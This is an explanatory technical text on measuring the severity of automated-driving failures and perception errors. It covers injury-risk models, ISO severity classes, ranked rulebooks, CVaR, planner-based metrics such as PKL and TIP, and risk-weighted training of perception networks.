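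Closing speed can put failures in the wrong order when different road users are involved. By Monfort and Mueller's formula, a car that hits an average adult at 5 metres per second (18 km/h) has about a 6% chance of seriously injuring that person. The collision in the last row of the table above has three times the closing speed but a risk of 1.6% per occupant. Delta-V doesn't solve the problem either. *The relationship between road traffic collision dynamics and traumatic brain injury pathology* reports a higher risk of moderate or severe brain injury for pedestrians and cyclists than for car occupants at every delta-V. Risk differs even among vulnerable road users, as Waymo (2024) found for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in 335 collisions recorded by dashboard cameras.

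### How Waymo uses injury risk

For people in vehicles, Waymo uses the injury risk model that McMurry, Cormier and colleagues present in *An omni-directional model of injury risk in planar crashes*. The model covers impacts from any direction and accounts for the occupant, the vehicle and the crash. It does not cover pedestrians or cyclists, for whom Waymo has separate injury risk curves based on impact speed.

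*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of how the car responds when another road user does something surprising. Because even a good driver can't avoid every collision, the tests compare the car with a model of a human driver who is sober and watching the road. The comparison counts both collisions and "serious injury events", which are collisions whose probability of a MAIS3+ injury reaches a threshold. Waymo set the threshold at 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The threshold for children is lower because the pedestrian injury-risk curves did not account for age.

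A threshold makes results easy to count, but it discards most of what the injury model calculated. A collision between vehicles with a 4.9% risk counts as no event, and one with a 60% risk counts the same as one with 5%. On Wang's curve, none of the crashes in the table would count as a serious injury event. The thresholds alone also don't show how strict the test is. The threshold for adult pedestrians is twice the one for vehicles, which looks lenient, but Waymo also gives its model driver a faster reaction in those scenarios, so the car has a harder standard to meet.

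Measuring injury risk also captures the benefit of making a crash less severe. Waymo simulated its software in reconstructed crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The software avoided the collision in 82% of simulations and reduced the risk of serious injury in another 10%. A count of collisions would include that 10% as failures despite the reduced risk.

### Severity classes in the standards

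Car makers classified the severity of failures long before driverless cars. ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, sorts harm into four classes, from S0 (no injuries expected) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers the design stage in which engineers assign these classes. For each hazard, engineers also estimate exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, from E1 to E4) and controllability (how easily the driver or others can still prevent harm, from C1, easily, to C3, hardly at all).

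A table in the standard converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which determines how much care the design requires. The result is the same as adding the three digits. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. For example, a car's failure to brake in fast traffic may have severity S3 and exposure E4. If an attentive driver can easily step in (C1), the total is 8, which gives ASIL B. Without a driver (C3), the total is 10, which gives ASIL D, although the crash would be just as severe.

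An ASIL is therefore a poor guide to severity. According to a study of automatic lane centring done for NHTSA, a hazard of class S3 can get ASIL A or no ASIL at all because the situation is rare or easy to control, but this doesn't make the hazard less severe. In the study, the same hazard can also get a lower ASIL when a brake fault causes it than when a steering fault does, because the driver can still steer when only the brakes have failed.

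The severity classes can describe individual collisions, though coarsely. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, classified all 47 contacts between Waymo's cars and other road users or objects over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix. Eighteen were real, and 29 came from simulations of what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Using delta-V and the direction of the force, they put 30 contacts in S0, 17 in S1 and none in S2 or S3. S1 begins at a 10% chance of a minor injury, but it also included a simulated collision with a left-turning car that came close to S2. They therefore split S1 by whether any vehicle's airbags deployed or would have deployed, which was true of eight of the 17 contacts. A falsifier that used only the four classes would have the same problem as one that used robustness, because most of its failures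 would tie.

ISO 26262 also covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. The lane-centring study excludes perception failures that don't stem from faulty electronics, such as those in poor light. The same exclusion would rule out most of the failures discussed so far, including Cruise's in San Francisco. Those failures fall under a second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards that arise because the specification was inadequate or because the system, working as built, doesn't perform well enough. A detector that loses cars in low sun is one example. ISO 21448 extends the assessment of harm to failures in which nothing is broken, without adding a new scale of harm. Developers who follow it decide in advance what remaining risk they will accept. ISO has since marked both standards for revision.

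*When and How Severely* (2026) applies this standard to a driving model that turns camera images and language into a planned path. For each type of scenario, the paper measures how much disturbance the model tolerates before its path error exceeds a set limit, and how often the resulting failures are severe. The model tolerated the same amount of disturbance in stop-signal and overtaking scenarios, but its failures at stop signals were much more often severe. How easily the model failed in a scenario did not predict how severe its failures were, so the paper proposes that developers report both.

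### Ranked rules

Probabilities of injury can't be used to compare a collision with a broken traffic rule or an uncomfortable stop. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) compare such outcomes without converting them into one unit. They developed the method for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives a drive a violation score, which is zero if the drive complies. The rules have an order of priority. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less.

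Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that can't stop in time for an obstacle and can only get around it by crossing a double solid line. Avoiding collisions ranks above respecting the line, so the car crosses. They want the violation scores to be informative when a car has to break a rule. "No collisions" would give no guidance once a collision with a person is unavoidable, so they score that rule by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, which means that slowing down still lowers the violation score.

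The order need not rank every pair of rules. Censi and colleagues describe a rulebook that does not rank staying in lane against keeping clear of an obstacle. A path that squeezes past the obstacle and a path that leaves the lane are then incomparable, so the developer can choose either. This is useful in a specification, but it complicates a search, which requires choosing which of two failures to pursue.

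A more serious drawback of a strict ranking is that no amount of a lower-ranked harm can outweigh the smallest amount of a higher-ranked one. Another example has two collision rules and ranks collisions that are the car's own fault above those that someone else causes. The car therefore hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle, which seems sensible. Taken literally, though, the same order would have the car accept a violent crash caused by another driver to avoid the slightest scrape that is its own fault. Ranking harm to people above fault removes this problem but creates a smaller one, because a trivial difference in harm would then override any difference in fault.

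Chang and colleagues turn a ranking into a single number by giving each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it, then adding the weights of the rules the car broke. Four rules in strict order have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking only the top rule (8) counts as worse than breaking the other three (7). The total depends only on which rules were broken, so the scrape and the crash again get the same total. They also compute a separate violation score for each rule, using kinetic energy for collisions.

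### Value at risk and CVaR

Once each failure has a severity, a tester needs a way to summarise the severities of a set of failures. Suppose a search finds 100 failures, 90 with a closing speed of 2 metres per second, nine at 8 and one at 20. The mean is 2.72 metres per second, which makes the set look harmless.

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest value for which at least a chosen share of outcomes are at or below it. Here the 90% VaR is 2 metres per second, because 90 of the 100 failures are at or below that speed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the outcomes beyond that share. Here those are the worst ten failures, so the CVaR is (9 × 8 + 20) / 10 = 9.2 metres per second.

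VaR is risky to use alone because it doesn't measure how severe the failures beyond it are. If the worst failure happened at 40 metres per second instead of 20, the 90% VaR would still be 2 and the 99% VaR would still be 8. The mean would rise only from 2.72 to 2.92, but CVaR would rise from 9.2 to 11.2. Moss and colleagues report all of these measures, along with the worst single case.

The exact definition of CVaR matters when many failures have the same severity. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, define it as the expected cost, given that the cost is at least as high as the VaR. That works for costs that vary smoothly. In this example, however, all 100 failures are at least as fast as the VaR of 2, so the formula would return the ordinary mean. A version that handles ties is

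CVaR = VaR + (average excess over VaR, counting smaller values as zero) / (1 − α)

where α is the chosen share, here 0.9. The excess is 6 for nine failures, 18 for one and zero for the rest, which averages 0.72 over all 100. Dividing by 0.1 and adding 2 gives 9.2.

Using CVaR still requires choosing a measure of severity. The next table shows how much of the total severity comes from each group of failures if severity rises in proportion to closing speed, its square (as energy does) or its fourth power (as in Joksch's rule).

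| Cost rises with | 90 failures at 2 m/s | 9 failures at 8 m/s | 1 failure at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| closing speed | 66% | 26% | 7% |
| its square | 27% | 43% | 30% |
| its fourth power | 1% | 19% | 81% |

All three measures rank the failures in the same order, but they can lead to different decisions about what to repair. Eliminating the 90 slow collisions removes two thirds of the total severity under the first measure and almost none under the last. The choice of measure therefore matters most when an engineer has time for only one repair and must choose between a common minor failure and a rare grave one. These figures also cover only the failures that the search found, and if the search targets violent crashes, they will make up a larger share of those failures than they would on the road.

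### Who sets the weights

In practice, developers make most of these choices. Waymo chose its own injury thresholds and its own model driver. Censi and colleagues would prefer national regulation to set the priorities between rules, after public debate, and leave developers to fill in the rest. ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", without specifying those concepts.

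*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examines the United Nations and European Union rules for automated vehicles. Both require the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline, but neither makes clear which kinds of harm count. According to the review, developers probably cannot deal in practice with anything beyond accident statistics until the rules clarify this.

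One way to compare different harms is to measure them in money. Moss and colleagues cite earlier work that measures a crash by the expected compensation, including medical bills and lost earnings. A broken leg and a broken windscreen can then be added together. But because lost earnings are included, the same injury counts as more severe if the victim is well paid, and few people would want a car to decide whom to avoid on that basis.

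Another approach is to not let a reduction in one type of injury offset an increase in another. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) requires an automated system to cause fewer injuries than human drivers at every injury level, so preventing minor injuries can't make up for extra deaths. Waymo's tests likewise require a result at least as good as the model driver's in each group of scenarios, and for vehicles and vulnerable road users separately. This is a demanding way to approve a system, because a car that halved deaths but slightly increased minor injuries would fail. It also gives little help to a falsifier, which still has to choose between using its next simulation to look for a possible death or for a hundred possible minor injuries.

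### When a weight is wrong

On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software in all 672 of its vehicles that could drive without a human. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), it listed four conditions that together could lead to such a collision. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface. The car's perception system had given the pole a low damage score. The pole was in the car's intended path, and nothing else near it was something the car would have avoided.

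Waymo doesn't define the damage score in the report, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. A car needs such an estimate, or it would brake as hard for a plastic bag as for a bollard. The perception system had evidently detected the pole, since it gave the pole a score. A benchmark that counts detections could therefore have marked the pole as found, even though the score was wrong.

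The recall shows why the severity of a failure should come from outside the system under test, for example from the simulator's record of what the car hit and how fast. If a falsifier took its weights from the car's own damage scores, it would rank collisions with poles near the bottom, and engineers would look at them last or not at all. Even with an outside source, underestimating severity is worse than overestimating it. An engineer who spends an afternoon on an overrated failure will notice that it is harmless, but a dangerous failure with too low a weight is hidden among thousands of trivial ones. A tester can guard against this by ranking the same failures under several reasonable definitions, such as closing speed, injury risk and a rulebook, and investigating any failure that comes near the top of at least one ranking.

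Waymo updated its software to improve the scores and also added hard road edges to its maps near poles. Because the collision required all four conditions, a correct map could keep the car away from a pole even if the damage score was still too low.

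## Scoring a perception error by the decision it changes

Researchers can grade a failure by impact speed or injury risk only if there is a collision, and recorded drives contain almost none because the driver saw the traffic and stopped in time. To rank a detector's errors on this data, researchers ask how each error would have changed the next decision. Most give a planner the true objects, then the detected ones, and compare the results. Others replace the planner with a few equations. Neither approach needs a simulator, so both can cover every frame of a large dataset.

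### How far the plan moves

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed an early score of this kind, planning KL-divergence (PKL). They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. The network receives a map and the objects around the car over the last two seconds. For each quarter of a second over the next four seconds, it returns a heat map with the probability that the car will be in each 0.3-metre square. To score a detector, they run the network on the objects that human annotators marked, which gives P, and on the detector's objects, which gives Q. They then add up the difference over all future times:

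PKL = sum over future times of D(P ‖ Q), where D(P ‖ Q) = sum over squares of P × ln(P / Q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. Suppose the ego vehicle can reach only two squares, one by braking and one by carrying on. With the true objects, the network gives braking a probability of 90% and carrying on 10%. If the detector misses the car ahead, these become 20% and 80%, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15. If the detector instead misses a car parked in a side street, the probabilities don't change, and the divergence is zero.

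Philion and colleagues tested whether the network had learned which objects matter. They deleted five vehicles from each scene, choosing them by distance or by speed. The nuScenes detection score hardly depended on which five they deleted, whereas the PKL score was worse when the deleted vehicles were close or fast. The error with the worst PKL score in a leading detector was a false detection just in front of the ego vehicle, which made the truck ahead appear to be moving backwards.

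They also compared the score with human judgement. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw pairs of two-second clips of the same scene with different artificial errors and chose the more dangerous one. In 730 responses on 75 scenes, the workers agreed with PKL rather than the nuScenes score 79% of the time. The study included only pairs on which the two scores disagreed, so 79% is not the share of all errors that PKL ranks correctly. Some workers may have misunderstood the task. One commented that the car "runs into an object", although the clips only showed detection errors.

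### What the changed plan costs

A small change of plan can do more harm than a large one. In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) compare a car that loses some time making a wide detour around a cone that isn't there with a car that moves only slightly to one side but hits a real cone. PKL would probably rate the detour as worse.

Li and Yang therefore use the planner's own utilities, the numbers by which it compares the outcomes of its possible actions. Let a* be the action with the highest expected utility (EU) in the true scene and a any alternative. The planner's preference for a* is EU(a*) − EU(a). The score, called TIP after the paper's title, is the largest fall in this preference when detected objects replace true ones:

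TIP = minimum over a of [preference in the detected scene − preference in the true scene]

In one of their examples, a car 2 metres wide drives along the middle of a 6-metre-wide road with a cone near the left edge. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, a hard stop −5, and driving on safely 0. In the true scene, the planner scores driving on 5 higher than stopping. If the detector places the cone 2 metres too far to the right, in the car's path, the planner scores stopping 5 higher than driving on, so TIP is −10. If the detector instead places the cone at the right-hand edge, 5 metres from its true position, the planner still scores driving on 5 higher, so TIP is zero.

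TIP also depends on what the car could have done about the object. Li and Yang consider a gently braking car that needs about 30 metres to stop from 14 metres per second. Missing a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead gets a worse TIP than missing one 20 metres ahead, because the car would hit the nearer one even after detecting it. PKL ranks missing the nearer one as worse. TIP's order seems right, but detecting the nearer obstacle would still cut the impact speed from 14 to about 9 metres per second, and the impact energy to 41%. TIP can reflect this only if the planner's utilities depend on impact speed.

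Ten human drivers compared 258 pairs of scenarios with errors from a real detector. Where TIP and PKL disagreed, the drivers agreed with TIP 61% of the time. Li and Yang scored their own detector at successive stages of training. The nuScenes score tended to rise over all 15 passes through the training data, but neither TIP nor PKL improved much after the seventh. The later passes apparently improved mostly detections that made no difference to the planner.

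A similar comparison can run inside a moving car, where nobody has marked the true objects. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, rely on a monitor that notices contradictions, such as an obstacle that the radar reports and the camera does not. The software builds a plausible alternative scene that includes the obstacle, then predicts many possible futures for both scenes. Each future has a cost, for example one that rises as the time to collision falls. The relative scenario risk is

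Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

where A is the cost in the perceived scene, B the cost in the plausible scene, and θ a threshold that A seldom exceeds. Suppose 950 of 1,000 futures stay at or below the threshold in the perceived scene. If 380 of those exceed it once the obstacle is added, the risk is 40%, and the car should probably slow down. If only ten do, the obstacle is probably well out of the way and the risk is about 1%.

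On 100 failure scenarios built with nuPlan, a planning benchmark, this method's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was twice that of the best earlier method. But this method can only assess failures that the monitor detects. If the camera and the radar both miss an obstacle, their readings don't conflict, and the car gets no warning.

### Braking and steering effort

PKL and TIP require a planner, and their values have no physical unit. Kaul and colleagues instead use equations of motion to calculate how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake or steer because of an error. They score each error over its whole duration and use different measures for missed objects and phantoms.

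Both braking measures start from the same calculation. While the ego vehicle reacts, it gets closer by the closing speed Δv times the reaction time t. It then has to lose the closing speed in the remaining distance. If the object is R metres ahead and keeps a constant speed, the necessary deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

The table uses a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and Kaul and colleagues' severity classes for missed objects.

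| Distance to the missed car (m) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking demanded (m/s²) | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Class | safe | safe | moderate | critical | imminent |

The score for a missed object is the maximum deceleration rate (MDR), the highest deceleration demanded in any frame of the miss, capped at 10 m/s². The vehicle that a detector missed for about 16 seconds in the ego vehicle's lane had only a moderate MDR of 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles were slowing to a stop.

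These values are rough at short range. Kaul and colleagues measure R to the object's centre. If two cars, each 4.5 metres long, have their centres 10 metres apart, the gap between their bumpers is only 5.5 metres. Stopping in that gap would take 20 m/s² instead of 7.1, which is harder than any ordinary car can brake. The MDR can also be too high, because for missed objects the equations include the object's own acceleration and keep it constant. In the braking example, suppose the detector misses the car ahead for 0.3 seconds and the ego vehicle takes another 0.3 to react. The equations then give 8.8 m/s², although 7.1 would be enough to avoid contact. The result is too high because the equations keep the car ahead decelerating after it has stopped, as if it rolled backwards.

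For a phantom, the score is the false speed reduction (FSR), the average braking demand multiplied by the phantom's duration. The phantom that lasted 19 seconds had an FSR of 7.2 m/s, almost as much as the car's speed of about 8 m/s. A long phantom that demands gentle braking can score higher than a short one that demands hard braking. One that lasted 24 frames and demanded 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s, while one that lasted three frames and demanded 6.4 m/s² scored 9.5 m/s. This order makes sense for delay and discomfort but may be the wrong way round for safety, since sudden hard braking is more likely to cause a rear-end collision.

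Steering may be easier than braking, so Kaul and colleagues also calculate the lateral evasion acceleration (LEA), the sideways acceleration needed to get past the object. They assume both vehicles are 1.8 metres wide and add a margin of 0.5 metres, so the centres must end up 2.3 metres apart. If the object is 0.7 metres to one side, the ego vehicle has to move 1.6 metres. Moving a distance y in time T takes an acceleration of 2y/T², so the ego vehicle needs 0.4 m/s² with 2.7 seconds left after the reaction time and 3.2 m/s² with one second left. One missed car in the ego vehicle's lane had an MDR at the cap of 10 m/s² but an LEA of about 0.5 m/s². A gentle lane change would have been enough if the next lane was free, which the calculation doesn't check.

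Before computing any of these scores, Kaul and colleagues filter out objects that could not reach the ego vehicle. They surround each vehicle's predicted position with an ellipse covering the places it might reach by braking, accelerating or swerving, and discard an object if its ellipse never meets the ego vehicle's within five seconds. This filter is very permissive, keeping 98% of missed objects. An ellipse extends 0.9 + τ² metres to each side after τ seconds, so after five seconds two cars driving side by side 50 metres apart still count as a possible collision. The filter also ignores lanes and kerbs. About 90% of the missed cars with a critical MDR in nuScenes are outside the ego vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter filter, which moves each vehicle's outline along a single predicted path, keeps only 2% of missed objects, but can discard one that would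 become dangerous if either driver swerved.

Kaul and colleagues applied the scores to three detection systems on the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets. Depending on the system and the measure, 65% to 93% of errors scored below the thresholds for criticality. The share of harmless errors is probably even higher, because many irrelevant objects pass the filter.

The scores can also change which system looks better. On nuScenes, CenterPoint reported more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 compared with 36,239), but the total speed loss from its phantoms would have been a third smaller. BEVFusion reported only 3,440 phantom cars but had the highest number of critical misses (919, compared with 696 for AB3DMOT). These counts depend on the minimum confidence for a detection, which Kaul and colleagues set to the same low value for all three systems. They recommend using the scores to find errors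 to examine more closely and advise against using them to certify a vehicle.

### Errors in an object's position

A detector can also find a car but report it in the wrong place. The nuScenes rules treat reporting a car 2 metres too far away as equal to reporting it 2 metres too close, although the first error makes the ego vehicle brake too late and the second makes it brake early. Liao, Cheng and colleagues score the two errors differently in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), using a measure they introduced in *USC* (2022). It requires the reported box, seen from the ego vehicle, to cover the whole object and to be no farther away than the object.

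USC = (share of the object that the box covers in the camera view) × (true distance / reported distance, at most 1)

Suppose the rear of the car ahead is 10 metres away and the detector reports a box of the right size at 12 metres. The box looks 10/12 as wide and as tall as the car, so it covers about 69% of the car. Multiplying this by the distance ratio of 0.83 gives a USC of about 0.58. The paper averages the ratio over three points on the object, which makes little difference here. A box reported at 8 metres would get a perfect score of 1.

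A detector could therefore get a perfect USC by reporting every object as huge and very close, but an ego vehicle relying on it would hardly move. To prevent this, Liao and colleagues average USC with the nuScenes detection score, which also penalises missed objects and detections of objects that don't exist.

They had previously checked the scores against collision rates in closed-loop simulation. The correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for mean average precision, 0.81 for both the nuScenes score and USC alone, and 0.93 for the two combined, so the improvement over the nuScenes score came from combining them. A correlation across detectors helps a developer choose one, but it doesn't establish that the score ranks a single detector's errors correctly.

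Liao and colleagues also used the idea in training. They trained SparseDrive, a model that learns detection and planning together, with an added penalty for poorly covering the near side of an object. On nuScenes recordings, the collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, although its nuScenes detection score, the usual measure, also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%.

### When better detection makes the decision worse

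If perception were perfect, none of these scores would find anything to penalise. It is tempting to conclude that every improvement in detection also improves the decision, or at least does no harm. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, tested this by running the same detector on small and large versions of each image. The larger version takes more computation and usually gives better detections. They define the decision value of the upgrade as

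V = loss(decision from the small image) − loss(decision from the large image)

The loss measures how bad a decision is in the true scene, so V is negative if the upgrade makes the decision worse.

The simplest decision rule resembles emergency braking. It uses the objects detected in a corridor 2.4 metres wide to calculate the braking needed to stop 2 metres behind the most urgent one. Depending on the result, the car keeps its speed, brakes at 2.5 m/s² or brakes at 6 m/s². The loss is the square of any shortfall in braking, plus 0.12 times the square of any excess, plus small terms for changing the command and for very large shortfalls. The loss is therefore 36 if the car keeps its speed when it needs to brake at 6 m/s², and about 4.4 if it brakes at 6 m/s² when no braking is needed.

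In one nuScenes frame, the detector found a bus in the large image that it had missed in the small one. The bus was real but outside the ego vehicle's path. The software estimated the bus's position from a single camera, wrongly placed it inside the corridor, and braked hard. V was −4.44, even though the detector had corrected a false negative.

Such cases were common. Cong and Luong tested the upgrade on four collections of recorded drives with several decision rules, including a controller that chooses a short path around obstacles, the learned planner behind PKL, and the published planner PDM-Closed. Under most of these rules, the upgrade left the loss unchanged in most frames. When it changed the loss, it made the decision worse 34% to 62% of the time. The table gives some of the results.

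| Dataset and decision rule | Frames in which the loss changed | Share made worse | Total loss removed by upgrading every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, braking | 2,075 of 8,008 | 34% | 52% |
| nuScenes (850 scenes), braking | 2,893 of 34,149 | 47% | 1% |
| nuScenes (85 scenes), PKL's planner | 1,612 of 2,655 | 49% | 2% |
| nuPlan, PDM-Closed | 45 of 1,440 | 44% | 10% |
| NAVSIM, PDM-Closed | 1,004 of 12,146 | 62% | 1% |

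The harm came mostly from new phantoms. In the smaller nuScenes sample, Cong and Luong gave the braking rule the true positions of correctly detected objects, to separate detection errors from position errors. In 76% of the frames where the decision got worse, the rule reacted to a phantom that the detector reported only with the larger image. In 62% of the frames where the decision improved, the detector used the larger image to find an object that mattered and that it had previously missed.

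The share of worse decisions is a poor summary on its own, because it ignores severity. On KITTI, a third of the changed decisions got worse, but the total harm was only 17% of the total benefit. Weighting decisions by their consequences also distinguished better detectors from comparable ones, which counting decisions barely did. When Cong and Luong replaced one detector with another that found almost the same share of objects, 45% to 52% of the affected braking decisions got worse. When they switched to clearly better detectors, 41% to 44% still got worse, but the total loss fell by 31% to 37%.

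Scores for perception alone were often wrong about whether an upgrade had helped. Cong and Luong compared four of them, such as the reduction in missed objects, with the decision value on nuScenes. In frames where both the score and the decision value changed, the two disagreed about whether the upgrade had helped in 25% to 33% of cases for the braking rule and in 50% to 51% for PKL's planner, which is no better than chance.

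### Other planners and later frames

A score based on one planner may not apply to another. In 79 of the nuScenes frames, the upgrade changed the loss for both the braking rule and PKL's planner, and in 40 of these it helped one and harmed the other. Cong and Luong also used PKL to choose the 20% of frames that would benefit most from the upgrade, and compared this choice with the best possible one, made with full knowledge of the decision values.

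| How the resulting decisions were judged | Choosing by PKL | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| PKL's planner, compared with its own plan for the true objects | 87% of the best possible gain | 12% |
| PKL's planner, compared with the human driver's path | 36% | 6% |
| Braking rule | 24% | 12% |

PKL worked very well when its own planner set the standard and much less well otherwise. That planner is also weak, since it predicts the human driver's path less accurately than the assumption that the car will keep its current velocity. Li and Yang accept that TIP's scores also depend on the planner, and they advise developers to verify the planner first and to compare only scores from the same planner.

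Open-loop scores can also reach impossible values. The highest FSR that Kaul and colleagues report for a phantom car is 200 metres per second (720 km/h), which is more speed than any car could lose. The figure is so high because each new frame requires hard braking again, as the car in the recording has not slowed down.

PKL and the decision value also leave out replanning and the persistence of errors. Philion and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle receives no new observations during its four-second plan and that other road users don't react to the vehicle. In their main results, Cong and Luong compute each frame's value with the car at its recorded speed and position, so twelve consecutive misses can get the same total as twelve similar misses spread over an hour.

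Cong and Luong tested whether single-frame values predict an upgrade's effect over the next eight seconds. Starting from nuPlan frames in which the upgrade had changed PDM-Closed's loss, they simulated those eight seconds twice, once with the upgrade in the first frame only and once without it. The safety loss over the eight seconds was the same in 64% of the 193 pairs. In 57% of the other 70, the single-frame value correctly predicted whether the upgrade would help or harm (95% confidence interval 41% to 73%). The test was too small to distinguish the prediction from chance.

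A similar experiment in CARLA with 172 frames was no more conclusive. Even without an upgrade, two runs from the same starting point differed. Only six upgrades had an effect larger than 95% of these random differences, and chance alone would produce about nine. To find out whether an error is dangerous, a tester therefore has to follow the car over many steps and estimate the risk that builds up.

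## Computing the long-run risk of a perception error

Corso and colleagues calculate how much harm a perception error leads to over the rest of a run, not only at the next decision. They assume the system makes a particular error in a particular state and then continues to make its usual mix of errors. This gives a risk value for every combination of state and error, which engineers can use to train a perception system that avoids the most dangerous errors.

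### Errors as actions in a decision process

The calculation uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. Each action has a cost and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The actions are usually the controller's commands, but Corso and colleagues keep the controller fixed and treat the perception errors as the actions.

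Let s be the true state, ε the error and g the controller. The controller receives the perceived state s + ε and issues the command g(s + ε), so the probability of moving to a new state s′ is

T(s′ | s, g(s + ε))

The command depends on the perceived state but acts on the true one. Nobody chooses the errors, which come at random from an assumed distribution π(ε | s) that can differ from state to state. With a cost function C, such as the speed of a collision, the total future cost is

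Z(s, ε) = C(s, ε) + γ C(s₁, ε₁) + γ² C(s₂, ε₂) + …

The later errors ε₁, ε₂ and so on follow π, and the discount factor γ can give later costs less weight. Z is random because the later errors are. The risk function is its CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes:

ρ(s, ε) = CVaR_α[Z(s, ε)]

With α = 0, the risk is the ordinary expected cost. As α approaches 1, only the worst sequences of later errors count. Corso and colleagues use α as a safety margin, because the assumed errors won't exactly match those of a perception system that nobody has trained yet.

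### Working backwards from the end of the run

A run has too many possible sequences of errors to list, so Corso and colleagues use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the run. In a simplified version of the braking example, suppose the detector has a 10% chance of missing the car ahead in each half-second, and the ego vehicle keeps braking once it has started. The cost is the closing speed at impact.

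If the ego vehicle has already lost 1.5 seconds of braking time, a detection now leads to a collision at 12 metres per second, and another miss leads to one at 15.5. The collision speed from this state is therefore 12 with a probability of 90% and 15.5 with a probability of 10%, which averages 12.4. A miss half a second earlier leads to this state, so it has the same distribution of collision speeds. Repeating this step gives the rest of the table.

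| Braking time already lost (s) | Average cost if the detector finds the car now | Average cost if it misses the car now | Difference | Worst tenth of outcomes after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 12.4 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| 1.5 | 12.0 | 15.5 | 3.5 | 15.5 |

Ordinary dynamic programming passes only the average cost back from step to step, which is not enough to calculate the worst tenth of costs. Corso and colleagues use a distributional version that passes back the whole distribution, stored as the probabilities of 50 fixed cost values. They calculate the distribution at each point on a grid of states and interpolate between points. They can then get the risk for any α with very little extra computation.

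### Errors of equal size with different risks

Corso and colleagues explain the method with a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. A neural network estimates the pendulum's angle and angular velocity from two consecutive camera images, and the controller sets the motor's torque, up to 2 newton metres. The system fails if the pendulum tilts more than 45 degrees.

Suppose the pendulum is at rest, tilted by 0.2 radians (11 degrees). The table applies their equations to three perception errors. A negative acceleration moves the pendulum back towards the vertical.

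| Error in the angle (rad) | Perceived angle (rad) | Torque (N·m) | Acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | +3.0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| +0.2 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

If the network overestimates the tilt, the motor pushes in the right direction but harder than necessary. If the network underestimates the tilt by the same amount, the motor does nothing and the pendulum falls further. Mean squared error, a common training loss, penalises both errors equally, even though the underestimate is riskier. The risk is higher still if the network also estimates that the pendulum is already swinging back, because the motor may then push it the wrong way.

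### Where errors matter

Some states are dangerous whatever the camera sees. To find the states in which accurate perception makes a difference, Corso and colleagues subtract the risk with no error from the risk with the worst error:

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

In the braking example, this weight is the "Difference" column. The danger keeps rising as the ego vehicle loses braking time, but the weight is highest after half a second, when a detection still prevents the collision and a miss makes it certain. After 1.5 seconds, the cars will collide in any case, and another miss only increases the speed of the collision. The weight also depends on how severity is measured. If all collisions were treated as equally severe, the weight would be zero in the last two rows.

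The pendulum has similar lost states. By the same equations, the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum back once it is at rest at more than about 24 degrees. At that point it has not yet failed, but better perception can't prevent the failure.

### Training on risk

Corso and colleagues use the risk function in two ways. One is to add it to the training loss L, which measures how far the estimate ŝ is from the true state:

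new loss = L(s, ŝ) + λ ρ(s, ŝ − s)

The original loss pushes all errors towards zero, while the risk term pushes those that remain in the safer direction, which for the tilted pendulum means overestimating the tilt. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The risk term has no effect in states where every error has the same risk, so it does not simply give dangerous states extra weight.

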